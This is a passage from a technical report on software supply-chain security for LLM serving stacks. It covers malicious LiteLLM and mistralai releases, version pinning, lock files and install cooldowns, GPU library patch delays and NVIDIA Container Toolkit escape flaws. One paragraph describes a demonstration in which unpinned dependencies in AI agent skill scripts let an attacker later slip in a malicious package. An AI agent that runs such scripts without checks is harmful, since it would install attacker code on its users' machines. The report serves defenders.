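LiteLLM passes requests to Mistral and many other providers, but it does not install mistralai. The malware ran only when a program imported mistralai, which LiteLLM never does. LiteLLM (2026) told users that it sends requests directly to Mistral's servers with httpx, a general-purpose web library, as it does for other providers.

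This choice means LiteLLM's developers have to write and maintain code that Mistral would otherwise supply, but it leaves one fewer publisher whose account an attacker could steal to put code on a gateway full of keys. The notice still told anyone who had installed mistralai 2.4.6 for their own code, alongside LiteLLM, to follow Mistral's guidance. If the attackers had used a startup file, as TeamPCP did in March, they would have infected such a shared installation even if no program ever imported mistralai.

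### The cases compared

| Case | Entry point | When the code ran | Who was spared, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | a private package's name, registered on PyPI | on import of triton | users of stable PyTorch, which did not need the package |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, March 2026 | stolen publishing credentials | on import of the gateway code | users of the library alone, and anyone who did not install that day |
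| LiteLLM 1.82.8, March 2026 | stolen publishing credentials | at the start of any Python program | anyone who did not install that day, or whose version limits excluded it |
| mistralai 2.4.6, May 2026 | malicious release of a genuine package | on import | LiteLLM, which calls Mistral without the package |
| flashinfer-jit-cache, June 2026 | unclaimed name on PyPI | would have run during the image build | everyone, as far as is known, because no attack came to light |

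In March the attackers reached laptops, build servers and image builds that were installing software. A LiteLLM server that had been running since the day before was safe unless something made it reinstall its packages. This is one reason lock files and waiting periods before upgrades are common advice.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image also escaped, which LiteLLM credits to the fixed versions in that image. Those did keep out the two bad releases, but Dholakia and Jaff also say that the credentials for publishing images were in the same environment as the PyPI token. If the attackers took those credentials too, image users were safe only because nobody used them to publish a malicious image. In October, attackers got LiteLLM's own pipeline to publish a malicious release, version 1.107.0, to the container registries as well as to PyPI.

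Leaving a package unused protected people in three of the four real releases, but it did nothing against LiteLLM 1.82.8.

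## Why do Python serving environments drift, and should their versions be fixed?

Many of the machines that installed malware with LiteLLM in March used the same instructions that had installed a clean version the day before. This is an example of environment drift, in which the same instructions can install different versions at different times or on different machines.

Drift starts because most Python packages accept a range of versions for each dependency, such as "3.5 or later". A Python installation normally holds only one version of each package, so two packages that required different exact versions of a third could not be installed together. Ranges avoid most of these conflicts, but they leave the installer to pick the exact versions, which is called version resolution.

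### From ranges to exact versions

Take three invented packages: engine, a serving engine; web, a web framework; and codec, an image decoder. The operator's requirements file has one line, engine>=2.0. On March 1 pip works through it roughly as follows:

1. It downloads the list of engine's releases from PyPI and discards any that do not support the machine's Python version, operating system or processor.
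2. It picks the newest release left, 2.1, and reads its metadata, which requires web>=1.2 and codec>=3.5.
3. It picks the newest suitable release of web, 1.4, which requires codec<4.
4. codec must now be at least 3.5 and below 4, so pip picks 3.8, although 4.0 is already out.

If pip had picked codec 4.0 first, it would have found that it conflicted with web's version limit, then backtracked and tried other versions. A large dependency tree may have several valid combinations of versions, and pip and uv, a faster installer with many of the same functions, can choose different ones.

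On March 20 web's developers release version 1.5, which accepts codec 4 but needs Python 3.12 or later. The operator's file stays the same.

| Installation | engine | web | codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, new server | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| April 1, new server with Python 3.12 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| April 1, new server with Python 3.11 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| April 1, the March server, same command run again | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

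One release changed two packages on the second server, neither of which the operator had named. The March server kept its versions because pip doesn't replace an installed package that still satisfies the requirements. If codec 4.0 turns out to have a flaw, only one of the three servers running in April will have it, and an auditor who inspects either of the others will miss it.

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by researchers at the security company SafeDep. An attacker writes a script that lists a dependency without a version. When someone reviews the script, the package is harmless or does not exist yet, so the reviewer has nothing malicious to find. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and uv installs it the next time the script runs. The demonstration concerned add-ons for AI agents, but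 a server that installs its packages each time it starts has the same weakness.

### What each control fixes

Replacing engine>=2.0 with engine==2.1 would change nothing in the example, because engine was the one package whose version had not changed. Upper limits help little unless they happen to exclude the malicious release. FutureSearch found 457 packages on PyPI that set an upper limit on the LiteLLM version, and 383 of those limits still allowed the malicious March releases. A common limit such as "below 2.0" guards against incompatible changes, but an attacker can publish a malicious release as the next small version increase.

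| Control | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| exact top-level versions | the packages the operator names | every transitive dependency |
| output of pip freeze | the version of every installed package | which file arrives under that version |
| lock file with hashes | the exact package files | anything bad in those files, and all software outside Python |
| image digest | every file in the image | the host's driver, and what the next build will contain |
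| private mirror | which packages machines can reach | anything bad that the mirror has already copied |

The command pip freeze lists every installed package with its version. PyPI's report on the LiteLLM attack warns that this list contains no hashes and so is not a lock file, although people often save it as one. A version number does not identify a single file, because one release can include a dozen wheels for different systems, and another index can offer a different file under the same name and version. Publishers can also add files to an existing release, although PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old.

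A requirements file can list a hash with each package, as in the line `litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:…` from *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, and pip rejects any download that does not match. Once one requirement has a hash, pip by default requires an exact version and a hash for every package, including transitive dependencies, which can still change when only top-level versions are fixed. Pip 26.2 added an option to turn this rule off, according to the *Announcement* (2026) from the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains pip.

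Hash checking shows only that a file matches the hash somebody recorded. A developer who regenerated a lock file at 11:00 UTC on March 24 could have recorded the hash of LiteLLM 1.82.8, and the malware would then have passed the check in every later installation from that file. Developers whose lock files predated the attack were safe if they didn't regenerate them that morning. FutureSearch's download figures fit this pattern, since downloads of clean versions skewed towards uv, whose users often have lock files, while pip accounted for 23,142 of the 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8.

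A lock file also protects only the people who install from it. If a library's developers lock their own builds but publish the library with a loose version requirement for a dependency, a user's installer may select a different version from the one the developers locked.

Until recently, each tool had its own lock format. PEP 751, a Python standard, defines a common one called pylock.toml. uv could already install from these files, and pip added support in version 26.1, released in April 2026, though its developers still call the feature experimental and may change it without notice. In *What's new in pip 26.1*, Willison (2026) ran the new lock command on two packages, Datasette and LLM, and got a file of 519 lines. Few people will read a file that long line by line, but they can compare it with an earlier version to see what changed. Each lock file pip creates covers only the Python version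 and type of machine it was created on, so a team with two kinds of server may need two files.

The project commands in uv follow its lock file, but "uv pip install" ignores that file and resolves the version ranges again. Operators can give pip a constraints file to limit the versions it may choose, but since pip 26.2 those limits no longer apply to the tools that pip downloads to build packages from source. Operators who upgrade pip and still want to control the version of setuptools must set a separate build constraint.

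An image digest fixes the system packages and compiled libraries in an image as well as the Python packages that a lock file covers. A tag doesn't fix any of these. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that when attackers released a malicious LiteLLM in October, the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to infected images until 14:20 UTC. Even operators who had chosen "main-stable" out of caution got the malware if their machines fetched the image while the tags pointed to infected images. A digest identifies only an image that has already been built, so rebuilding a week later from a file of version ranges can produce different contents under a new digest.

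With a private mirror, whoever runs the mirror decides which package versions can be installed, rather than each machine. If it is the only index a company's installers can reach, it can block new releases until someone approves them and prevent the name confusion that affected users of PyTorch's nightly builds in 2022. A mirror that automatically copies every new release adds little protection. Mirrors can also keep packages available after PyPI removes them, which helps when rebuilding an old server but is dangerous if PyPI removed the package because it was malicious.

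### Fixed versions or automatic updates?

Fixed versions let an operator test a set of packages and then run that same set. They make rollbacks possible and give an auditor one list to check against all the servers. They also keep out changes that are faulty but not malicious. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Java packages that found incompatible changes even in releases numbered as small fixes. An operator who updates automatically gets such changes whenever they are released.

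There is also a strong case for updating, because people often fix versions and don't go back to them. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, calls a dependency stale when its declaration does not fetch the latest release. By that definition, every fixed version becomes stale at the next release. This is harmless if the release only adds a feature, but serious if it closes a security hole like February's video flaw in vLLM. The research that Tanaka and colleagues review found that many developers were unaware of security advisories or reluctant to act on them. Projects that used automated reminders updated 1.6 times as often as others, but accepted only about a third of the proposed changes.

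Large dependency trees make the problem worse. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026), a review of research on how software falls behind its dependencies, lists rigid version policies and slow update habits among the causes. Serving images combine programming-language packages with operating-system packages, and the review adds that dependency trees containing both are harder to maintain.

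Evidence specific to machine-learning projects is limited. The best figures are Liu and colleagues' upgrade times for LLM repositories, but that study did not measure how far versions drift apart on running servers, so the size of that drift in production is unknown.

A malicious release does its damage within minutes of installation, but PyPI usually removes it within hours. Operators can therefore avoid most malicious releases by waiting a short time before installing new versions. An old flaw stays on the server until the operator acts, and a short wait adds little to the age of most flaws.

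### Waiting a few days

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes an installer ignore releases younger than a set age. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists several names for the setting, including cooldown, minimumReleaseAge, stabilityDays and uv's exclude-newer. pip calls it uploaded-prior-to. When pip 26.0 introduced the option in January 2026, it accepted only a fixed date, which *What's new in pip 26.0* (ichard26, 2026) recommends for reproducible builds. With a cutoff of March 15, for example, the invented requirements file above would again give web 1.4 and codec 3.8. Since pip 26.1 the option also accepts a number of days, and since 26.2 pip applies it to packages listed in a pylock.toml file.

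Waiting a day before installing new releases would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM releases on PyPI, two in March and one in October. The March versions were available for about two and a half hours. The October version went up at around 11:40 UTC and PyPI froze it by 13:23, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). The malicious telnyx package was available for less than four hours.

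Other attacks lasted longer. According to InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* (2026), the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week and that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and argues that most such attacks end within three days. The fake torchtriton package, however, stayed on PyPI for five days, so a three-day wait would have been too short, but a seven-day wait would have been long enough.

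Both reviews cover well-known attacks, so they can't show how many malicious releases are still unnoticed, and they probably overstate the benefit of waiting. InfoQ mentions a backdoor in WordPress plugins that lay dormant for eight months before it activated on 400,000 sites. If waiting becomes normal, attackers have a reason to write more malware that does nothing for the first two weeks, although this would give scanners and researchers that time to examine the file.

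GitHub also says that waiting does little against a compromised build system. The October LiteLLM release came from one, but a one-day wait would have excluded it. Whether waiting helps here depends more on how long a bad release goes unnoticed than on how the attackers produced it.

Few projects chose to delay dependency upgrades before their tools did so automatically. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing upgrades. By April 30, 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the delay setting, 135 of them (9%) had adopted it. The share was 13.6% among repositories where Dependabot managed Python packages through pip. Most adopters chose seven days, and none dropped the setting entirely. Warnings from security checkers that the setting was missing prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. These projects were highly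 visible, so adoption was probably lower elsewhere.

GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced in July that Dependabot would wait three days by default before proposing a new release. This has probably changed the adoption figures more than advice has, but it covers only the upgrades that Dependabot proposes. A developer who runs "pip install litellm" still gets the newest release unless pip is also configured to wait, so PyPI recommends setting the wait once for the whole machine.

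The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to protect against Python supply chain attacks with uv* notes that when uv excludes a version for being too new, its error messages don't mention this. A developer may see only that no compatible version exists, and might remove the minimum-age setting to get the installation working.

### Who finds the bad release if everyone waits?

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting to install new releases works only if other people install the malware first, suffer for it and raise the alarm before the wait ends. Paterson considers this unsustainable as a rule for everyone, and unfair to those who never learned about the setting.

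The March attack supports part of the argument. Callum McMahon made the first report to PyPI because a laptop had crashed, and a one-day wait would have prevented the crash.

Automated scanners might have taken over the job of detecting malicious releases. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* claims that the company's tools detected and blocked the malicious versions within seconds of publication. That would have protected Sonatype's customers, but PyPI kept serving the files for two and a half hours. A scanner protects other users only if PyPI receives its warning and acts on it. The automatic quarantine of telnyx is more encouraging, although the first report took an hour and three quarters to arrive.

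The worry also depends on how many people delay installing new releases. Suppose nine in ten of the LiteLLM installations that took the newest version in March had been set to wait. At the rates PyPI reported, around 70 to 85 installations a minute would still have fetched the malware, or more than 4,000 in the first hour. Many would have been unattended build jobs, but somebody would probably still have noticed a bug as visible as March's. For a package with ten installations a day, detection would depend almost entirely on scanners.

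Paterson instead proposes an upload queue. PyPI would hold each release for some days before distributing it, so users' safety would not depend on a setting. Scanners and volunteers could examine the queued files, and maintainers would be notified, so they could spot a release that none of them had made. Debian already does something similar: packages wait at least two to ten days before moving into its testing distribution.

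A queue would deal with the fairness problem, and it would have kept the March uploads from reaching any user. But it would handle security fixes poorly. Paterson suggests showing the public what has changed in each queued release and offering faster review for a fee. Publishing the changes in a security fix reveals the flaw, so attackers could study it before any user can install the fix. A queue would need a private channel for security fixes and staff to judge which releases qualify.

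### What a delayed fix costs

Attackers have long compared old and new versions of programs to find the flaw that a fix removed, and AI tools have made this quick. LiteLLM (2026), announcing a private registry for its most serious fixes, says anyone can use a model to identify the vulnerability from its changes. The company now assumes that attack traffic, which used to follow advisories, "now follows releases". It gives no measurements, and it sells the enterprise licence whose holders get the early fixes. Its reasoning is still plausible, because the changes are public and reading them takes little skill or money.

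Some tools exempt security updates from the waiting period, but the exemption depends on a public advisory. Dependabot opens a security update as soon as GitHub knows of the flaw. According to GitHub's *Tame Dependabot*, this works only if the project has turned on security updates, the dependency graph and alerts. pip and uv have no such exemption, so someone has to notice the fix and override the wait for that package. If developers release a fix on Monday and publish the advisory on Thursday, a tool that relies on advisories holds the fix back for three days, while attackers can already read it.

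LiteLLM tried to remove that gap in October. Its developers had fixed a flaw that let a stranger take over the gateway of any customer with an enterprise licence and, in some configurations, run code on the host. They sent the fix privately to those customers on October 6 and published it with the advisory on October 27. Publication came a week later than planned because the company struggled to make sure that every customer had heard about the fix and installed it. A customer who missed the notice and whose installer had a seven-day wait would not have received the fix automatically until November 3, a week after attackers could read the details.

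The pilot also took a lot of work. The team had to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of three weeks moving fixes into older versions.

Rushing releases also weakened LiteLLM's security. The company normally required an account tied to a physical device in its office to approve each release. In the week of the October compromise, it had relaxed that rule to ship bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used two engineers' stolen tokens to approve one. Wang notes that the attacker also had an owner's token and could have removed the rule anyway, so relaxing it may not have changed the outcome. It did spare the attacker a step that might have drawn attention.

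The evidence favours fixing the versions that run and updating them often. An operator can lock every package with hashes, deploy the image by digest and refresh the lock file every week or two, waiting three to seven days after a release before adopting it. Security fixes need to be adopted faster, so someone can override the wait for the affected package alone and leave the rest of the lock file unchanged. That person should review what the new version changes, because an attacker could label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

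Such a routine would have helped the operator from the first section, who on March 24 had to choose between keeping vLLM's video flaw and installing LiteLLM's malware. With a three-day wait on new releases, an upgrade at 11:00 that morning would have installed a vLLM release with the fix, which was several weeks old, and skipped the two LiteLLM releases published minutes earlier.

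## How do fixed GPU library versions affect patching and inspection?

An operator can usually replace one Python package without changing the rest of the lock file. GPU libraries are harder to replace because PyTorch's developers choose the exact versions. To get a newer version, the operator normally has to wait for a new PyTorch release and then for a serving engine that works with it.

### From the chip to the serving engine

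A server with NVIDIA hardware works only if the versions of all these layers fit together:

1. **GPU.** Each generation runs its own kind of machine code, and NVIDIA eventually stops supporting old ones.
2. **Driver.** One part runs inside the operating system's kernel. Another, a shared library called libcuda.so, passes requests to it from ordinary programs.
3. **CUDA libraries.** These include cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices.
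4. **cuDNN and NCCL.** cuDNN contains routines for neural networks, and NCCL moves data between GPUs.
5. **PyTorch.** Its developers compile it against particular versions of the libraries above.
6. **Attention kernels.** These small GPU programs calculate how each token in a text relates to the others. Projects such as FlashAttention and FlashInfer supply them.
7. **Serving engine.** vLLM, for example, has compiled GPU code of its own.

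The data company Databricks ships most of this chain in one managed environment. Version 6 of that environment contains CUDA toolkit 13.0.2, cuDNN, NCCL, two generations of FlashAttention (one still in beta) and a package of precompiled FlashInfer code.

The rules are loosest between the driver and CUDA. A newer driver can always run software built for an older CUDA version, which NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* calls backwards compatibility. An older driver can also run a newer CUDA version within the same major series, as long as it meets the minimum in NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility*:

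| CUDA series | Minimum driver |
|---|---|
| 11.x | 450 |
| 12.x | 525 |
| 13.x | 580 |

A server with driver 570 can therefore run CUDA 12 images but not CUDA 13 images. The simplest remedy is to install driver 580 or later, since existing images will keep working. The alternative is the cuda-compat package, which lets a newer major CUDA series run on an older driver. NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility* limits this to data-centre GPUs, Jetson boards and some RTX cards. NVIDIA makes the package from the newer driver, so the operator has a second piece of driver code to patch. The old driver's kernel component stays on the host, along with any flaws in it.

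Meeting the minimum driver version may not be enough for every feature. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Compatible NVIDIA GPU drivers on Windows for CUDA Toolkit 13.0+* says the release notes now name only a driver branch for each CUDA version, such as R595 for CUDA 13.2, and infers that full support begins with that branch. A program built on CUDA 13.2 should start on driver 580, but some newer functions may not work.

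### What PyTorch fixes, and why

The metadata in PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026), released on October 28, contains these GPU requirements:

| Package | Purpose | Required version |
|---|---|---|
| cuda-toolkit | ten CUDA components, including cuBLAS | exactly 13.2.2 |
| nvidia-cudnn-cu13 | neural-network routines | exactly 9.26.0.51 |
| nvidia-nccl-cu13 | data exchange between GPUs | exactly 2.30.7 |
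| nvidia-cusparselt-cu13 | arithmetic on matrices with many zeros | exactly 0.8.1 |
| nvidia-nvshmem-cu13 | memory shared between GPUs | exactly 3.7.2 |
| cuda-bindings | access to CUDA from Python | at least 13.0.3, below 14 |
| triton | compiler for GPU code | any 3.9 release |

PyTorch's seven ordinary dependencies, such as sympy and jinja2, have no upper limit at all.

One reason for fixing exact versions is binary compatibility. Compiled code depends on the names of a library's functions and how they arrange data, which may change between versions. vLLM's developers had this problem when they built their wheel on CUDA 12.9 while PyTorch's wheels fixed cuBLAS at 12.8. The combination failed at runtime, according to vLLM's *[Build] Downgrade default CUDA version to 12.8 for PyTorch cu128 compatibility*, and the developers moved their default CUDA version back to 12.8.

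Speed is probably another reason. Libraries like cuBLAS and cuDNN contain several routines for the same calculation and choose one based on the chip and the size of the data. A new version may choose a different routine and run slower on some models, so PyTorch's developers would have to repeat their performance tests.

The choice of routine can also change the computed numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,000.4 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. GPU routines split long sums differently, which produces small differences like this. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model outputs.

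An operator who asks pip to install torch 2.15.0 together with a newer cuDNN will get a conflict. The operator can avoid this by installing the newer cuDNN without checking dependencies, but the server then runs a combination that PyTorch's developers may never have tested.

Strict version requirements can also prevent other software from being installed. In *'torch' wheels not compatible with 'cuda-toolkit' (CUDA 12 only)*, the GitHub user jameslamb reported that some of PyTorch's CUDA 12 wheels were incompatible with every cuda-toolkit package on PyPI. RAPIDS, a collection of GPU data-science libraries, depends on cuda-toolkit, so its newer releases could not be installed alongside those wheels.

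Upgrading a library may mean dropping support for some hardware. PyTorch's developers wanted version 2.11 to use cuDNN 9.15.1, which does not support NVIDIA's Volta generation. PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* explains that they therefore removed Volta support from the CUDA 12.8 builds and directed Volta owners to the older CUDA 12.6 builds.

### One flaw, from the bulletin to a serving image

On September 23, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced 11 flaws in the CUDA toolkit. One, CVE-2025-23275, was in nvJPEG, a library that decodes and encodes JPEG images on the GPU. An image with certain dimensions could make nvJPEG write outside its own memory, which might crash the program or leak data. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), the flaw affected every toolkit before CUDA 13.0, so anyone who needed the fix had to upgrade to a new major version.

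| Date | Release | Days after the bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | Amazon Linux, fixed CUDA packages | 21 |
| October 2025 | PyTorch 2.9.0, with CUDA 13 as an optional build | at most 38 |
| March 23, 2026 | PyTorch 2.11.0, with CUDA 13.0 as the default | 181 |
| April 27, 2026 | vLLM 0.20.0, with CUDA 13.0 as the default | 216 |

The Amazon date comes from AWS's *CVE-2025-23273* (2025), which covers another nvJPEG flaw that NVIDIA disclosed at the same time. Those packages would not have fixed a PyTorch server. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *May I ask when CUDA 13.0 is expected to be released* explains that PyTorch's wheels include all the CUDA libraries they need and do not use the toolkit installed on the machine. An administrator could therefore have patched the host in October and still had old libraries in the container.

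vLLM then had to wait for PyTorch. Its release notes for 0.20.0 say that as a rule of thumb vLLM follows PyTorch's choice of CUDA version. vLLM 0.12.0, from December 2025, still used CUDA 12.9, although PyTorch had offered a CUDA 13 build since October. The next version, vLLM 0.13.0, added CUDA 13 wheels for ARM processors. PyPI dates PyTorch 2.11.0 to March 23, and *vLLM v0.20.0 ships DeepSeek V4 + PyTorch 2.11 + FlashAttention 4* (2026) reported the matching vLLM release five weeks later.

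The 216 days reflect the pace of routine upgrades more than the response to an emergency. PyTorch's *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)* explains the move as a way to keep up with CUDA's development and give users one clear default, so the security fix was probably a by-product. The flaw was also fairly mild, since only a local user with a login could exploit it, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw the day after the bulletin.

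Most vLLM servers were probably not exposed to it either. vLLM installs torchvision, whose *decode_jpeg* function can use the GPU, but vLLM normally decodes images on the CPU with libraries such as Pillow. A flaw that let strangers run code through cuBLAS would surely have prompted faster releases, but we have no comparable case to estimate how much faster.

PyTorch moved from quarterly releases to one every two months in 2026, so a library fix that appears at a random moment waits about 30 days on average for the next PyTorch release. If vLLM again needs 35 days, the total is about 65 days, or 96 in the worst case. These figures assume that PyTorch's developers adopt the fix at the first opportunity, but they may have stopped accepting library changes some weeks before a release.

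Some operators could have had a patched library much sooner by using NVIDIA's containers. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 25.09* describes one, numbered for September 2025, that used CUDA 13.0. But its vLLM version, 0.10.1.1, could run unapproved code from a model's repository, so an operator who kept that image for its newer GPU libraries would have kept that flaw too. NVIDIA's containers have continued to use newer CUDA versions than PyTorch's wheels. The container in *PyTorch Release 26.06* used CUDA 13.3.0 in June 2026, while the October PyTorch wheel requires 13.2.2.

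Owners of older GPUs had no complete upgrade path. The nvJPEG flaw is fixed only in CUDA 13, which does not support the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. PyTorch kept publishing CUDA 12.6 wheels for these cards through version 2.14. Under PyTorch's *Notice* (2026), their owners must compile version 2.15 and later themselves, and building against CUDA 12.6 still leaves them with the faulty toolkit. They can avoid the flaw by keeping nvJPEG off the server or by never passing it images from untrusted sources.

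Old versions remain common elsewhere. vLLM 0.29.0 still offered a CUDA 12.9 image in September 2026. In February, Debian's *CVE-2025-23274* page listed the distribution's CUDA 11.2, 11.8 and 12.4 packages as vulnerable to a related nvJPEG flaw.

The *NVIDIA* page on stack.watch, which collects entries from the US vulnerability database, lists another nvJPEG flaw, dated November 3, 2026, that lets an attacker crash the library. PyTorch 2.15.0 had come out six days earlier. If the fix requires a toolkit newer than 13.2.2, users of that wheel will have to wait for another PyTorch release or override its requirements.

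### What closed libraries hide from an auditor

Exact versions make part of an audit easier. If a server has torch 2.15.0 installed with its normal dependencies, cuDNN should be version 9.26.0.51, and an auditor can compare its hash with the one on PyPI. But PyTorch's list is not a complete inventory. Its ten CUDA components don't include nvJPEG, so if another package bundles its own copy, a search for NVIDIA's package names may miss it.

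Knowing the version does not reveal what the code does. NVIDIA publishes the source of some components, including NCCL, but distributes cuBLAS, cuDNN and nvJPEG as machine code. Without the source, an auditor can't:

- confirm that a file contains only what NVIDIA's developers wrote
- review the code for undiscovered flaws in the ordinary way
- see what a security fix changed, or whether it covers every route to the flaw
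- correct the flaw in an older version and rebuild the library

The last of these matters most for patching. If someone finds a flaw in Pillow, a company can apply the fix to the version it already runs, but only NVIDIA can do that for nvJPEG in CUDA 12.

NVIDIA's descriptions of its flaws are often too brief for an operator to tell whether a particular server is exposed. The November entry for nvJPEG mentions only that an attacker could cause a division by zero, which might lead to denial of service. It doesn't name the function or the kind of image. The number of reported flaws is also rising, with stack.watch listing 418 in NVIDIA products so far in 2026, up from 174 in all of 2025. That count covers everything from cluster schedulers to training software, so it doesn't show that the CUDA libraries have become less safe.

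Auditors can still examine a closed library by recording which files the server loads and which network connections it opens. They can also feed the library damaged images and watch for crashes, or compare its results with those of an open-source decoder. Specialists can study the machine code, although this is slow and the licence may restrict it. Outside researchers do find flaws in NVIDIA's products. For example, NVIDIA credits Alex Matrosov with four CVEs in its acknowledgements.

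Inspection tools can have vulnerabilities too. The September 2025 bulletin included a flaw in nvdisasm, NVIDIA's program for turning compiled GPU code into readable instructions. An auditor who opened a malicious file with nvdisasm could have let it run code on their computer, so suspicious GPU programs are best examined on an isolated machine.

Checking for known flaws has become easier to automate. Since October 1, 2025, NVIDIA has published some of its security bulletins on GitHub in CSAF, a standard format that scanners can read, and it plans to cover more products.

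AMD's equivalent software, ROCm, is more open. AMD publishes the source code of most of its libraries, including rocBLAS, MIOpen and RCCL, its equivalents of cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL. An auditor can read that code, and a company can patch an old version and recompile it. The GPU firmware is still closed.

Although AMD's libraries are open source, serving software is still tied to particular versions of them. vLLM 0.29.0 has a separate package index for its AMD wheels, and the address names one ROCm version. Rebuilding is also a lot of work, as Red Hat's parallel stack for AMD chips shows. For most operators, the benefit of open source is that a distributor like Red Hat can fix a library without waiting for AMD. Small operators without such a supplier will probably wait for the next release, as they would with NVIDIA.

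### Host files inside the container

Unlike the other GPU libraries, libcuda.so is part of the driver and has to match the driver's kernel module on the host. Image builders therefore leave it out, and developers can't usefully link it into a static program. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit injects it from the host when a container starts. The toolkit does this with high privileges on a file system that the image's author prepared, so a mistake in this step can give a malicious image access to the host.

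| Flaw | Published | Possible result | Last affected version | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | access to the host's files | 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | access to the host's files | 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | code running with elevated permissions | 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | code execution and higher privileges | 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

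CVE-2024-0132 was a race between checking something and using it. In this kind of flaw, a program checks that a path is safe, but an attacker can change where the path leads before the program opens it. According to the AI vulnerability database AVID, a specially made image could reach the host's file system this way. The toolkit was vulnerable in its default configuration, but not when it used CDI, a standard way of describing which devices and files a container should receive. AVID describes CVE-2025-23359 as the same kind of race with the same result.

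CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in the hooks, the small programs that the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs to prepare a container. According to GCVE, an attacker could use the hooks to run code with elevated permissions. The security company Wiz named the flaw NVIDIAScape. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* calls the exploit trivial, rates its severity 9.0 out of 10 and says it affected AI services at major cloud providers.

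The July 2026 flaw was another race condition. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a severity of 8.5, rates the attack as difficult, and lists NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, as affected up to version 26.3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says its current systems ship the fixed toolkit, 1.19.1. Three of the four flaws in the table were similar race conditions, found over almost two years. More are likely as long as a privileged program has to handle untrusted file systems.

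Cloud providers that run their customers' images are most at risk. An operator that runs only images from its own build system is safer, but an attacker can still get in through the supply chain. For example, code in a fake flashinfer-jit-cache package could have prepared a vLLM image to attack the toolkit, and the malware could then have reached the host and every other container on it.

The driver has flaws too. In May 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24187, a memory error with a severity score of 8.8 in its Linux driver. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists version 580.159.03 and earlier among those affected. A driver can therefore meet CUDA 13's minimum version of 580 and still be vulnerable.

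Updating the host driver is technically simpler than updating the libraries, because a newer driver still runs the old images and the operator doesn't need a new PyTorch or vLLM release. The server does have to stop serving while the driver changes. Organisations may still delay the update. In the forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for GPU servers at a financial company asked whether patching was mandatory, since the servers had no outside connection and the attack required local access. Cutting off the network makes an attack less likely, but a malicious package or image that staff carry in would already have local access.

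Linux distributors can add further delay. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260216175* (2026) describes a SUSE update for the toolkit's library that fixed CVE-2024-0132 on February 16, 2026, almost 17 months after disclosure. SUSE may have fixed other product lines earlier, so this date alone does not show how quickly it usually releases fixes.

To establish what a GPU server is running, an auditor needs the image digest, plus each host's driver and toolkit versions as recorded when the container started.

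## Can an auditor list everything in a serving image and tell which flaws matter?

An image digest identifies a serving image exactly but doesn't show what is inside it. To find out, most auditors use a scanner, a program that lists an image's components and looks up their known flaws. Trivy, which TeamPCP compromised in March, is one scanner. Grype and OSV-Scanner are others.

### How a scanner makes its list

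Scanners rarely examine the code itself. They mostly read the records that package managers leave behind:

1. The scanner unpacks the image and looks for package records. On Debian and Ubuntu, the file /var/lib/dpkg/status has an entry for every system package. Each Python package has its own metadata folder.
2. It copies the names and versions into a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components. The main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX.
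3. It gives each component an identifier, often a package URL such as `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.14.0`.
4. It looks up each identifier in one or more vulnerability databases and reports every flaw whose version range includes the installed version.

In *SBOMproof*, Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues (2025) point out that reading records scales better than analysing every program and library. But names and version numbers can cause scanner errors even when the records are complete.

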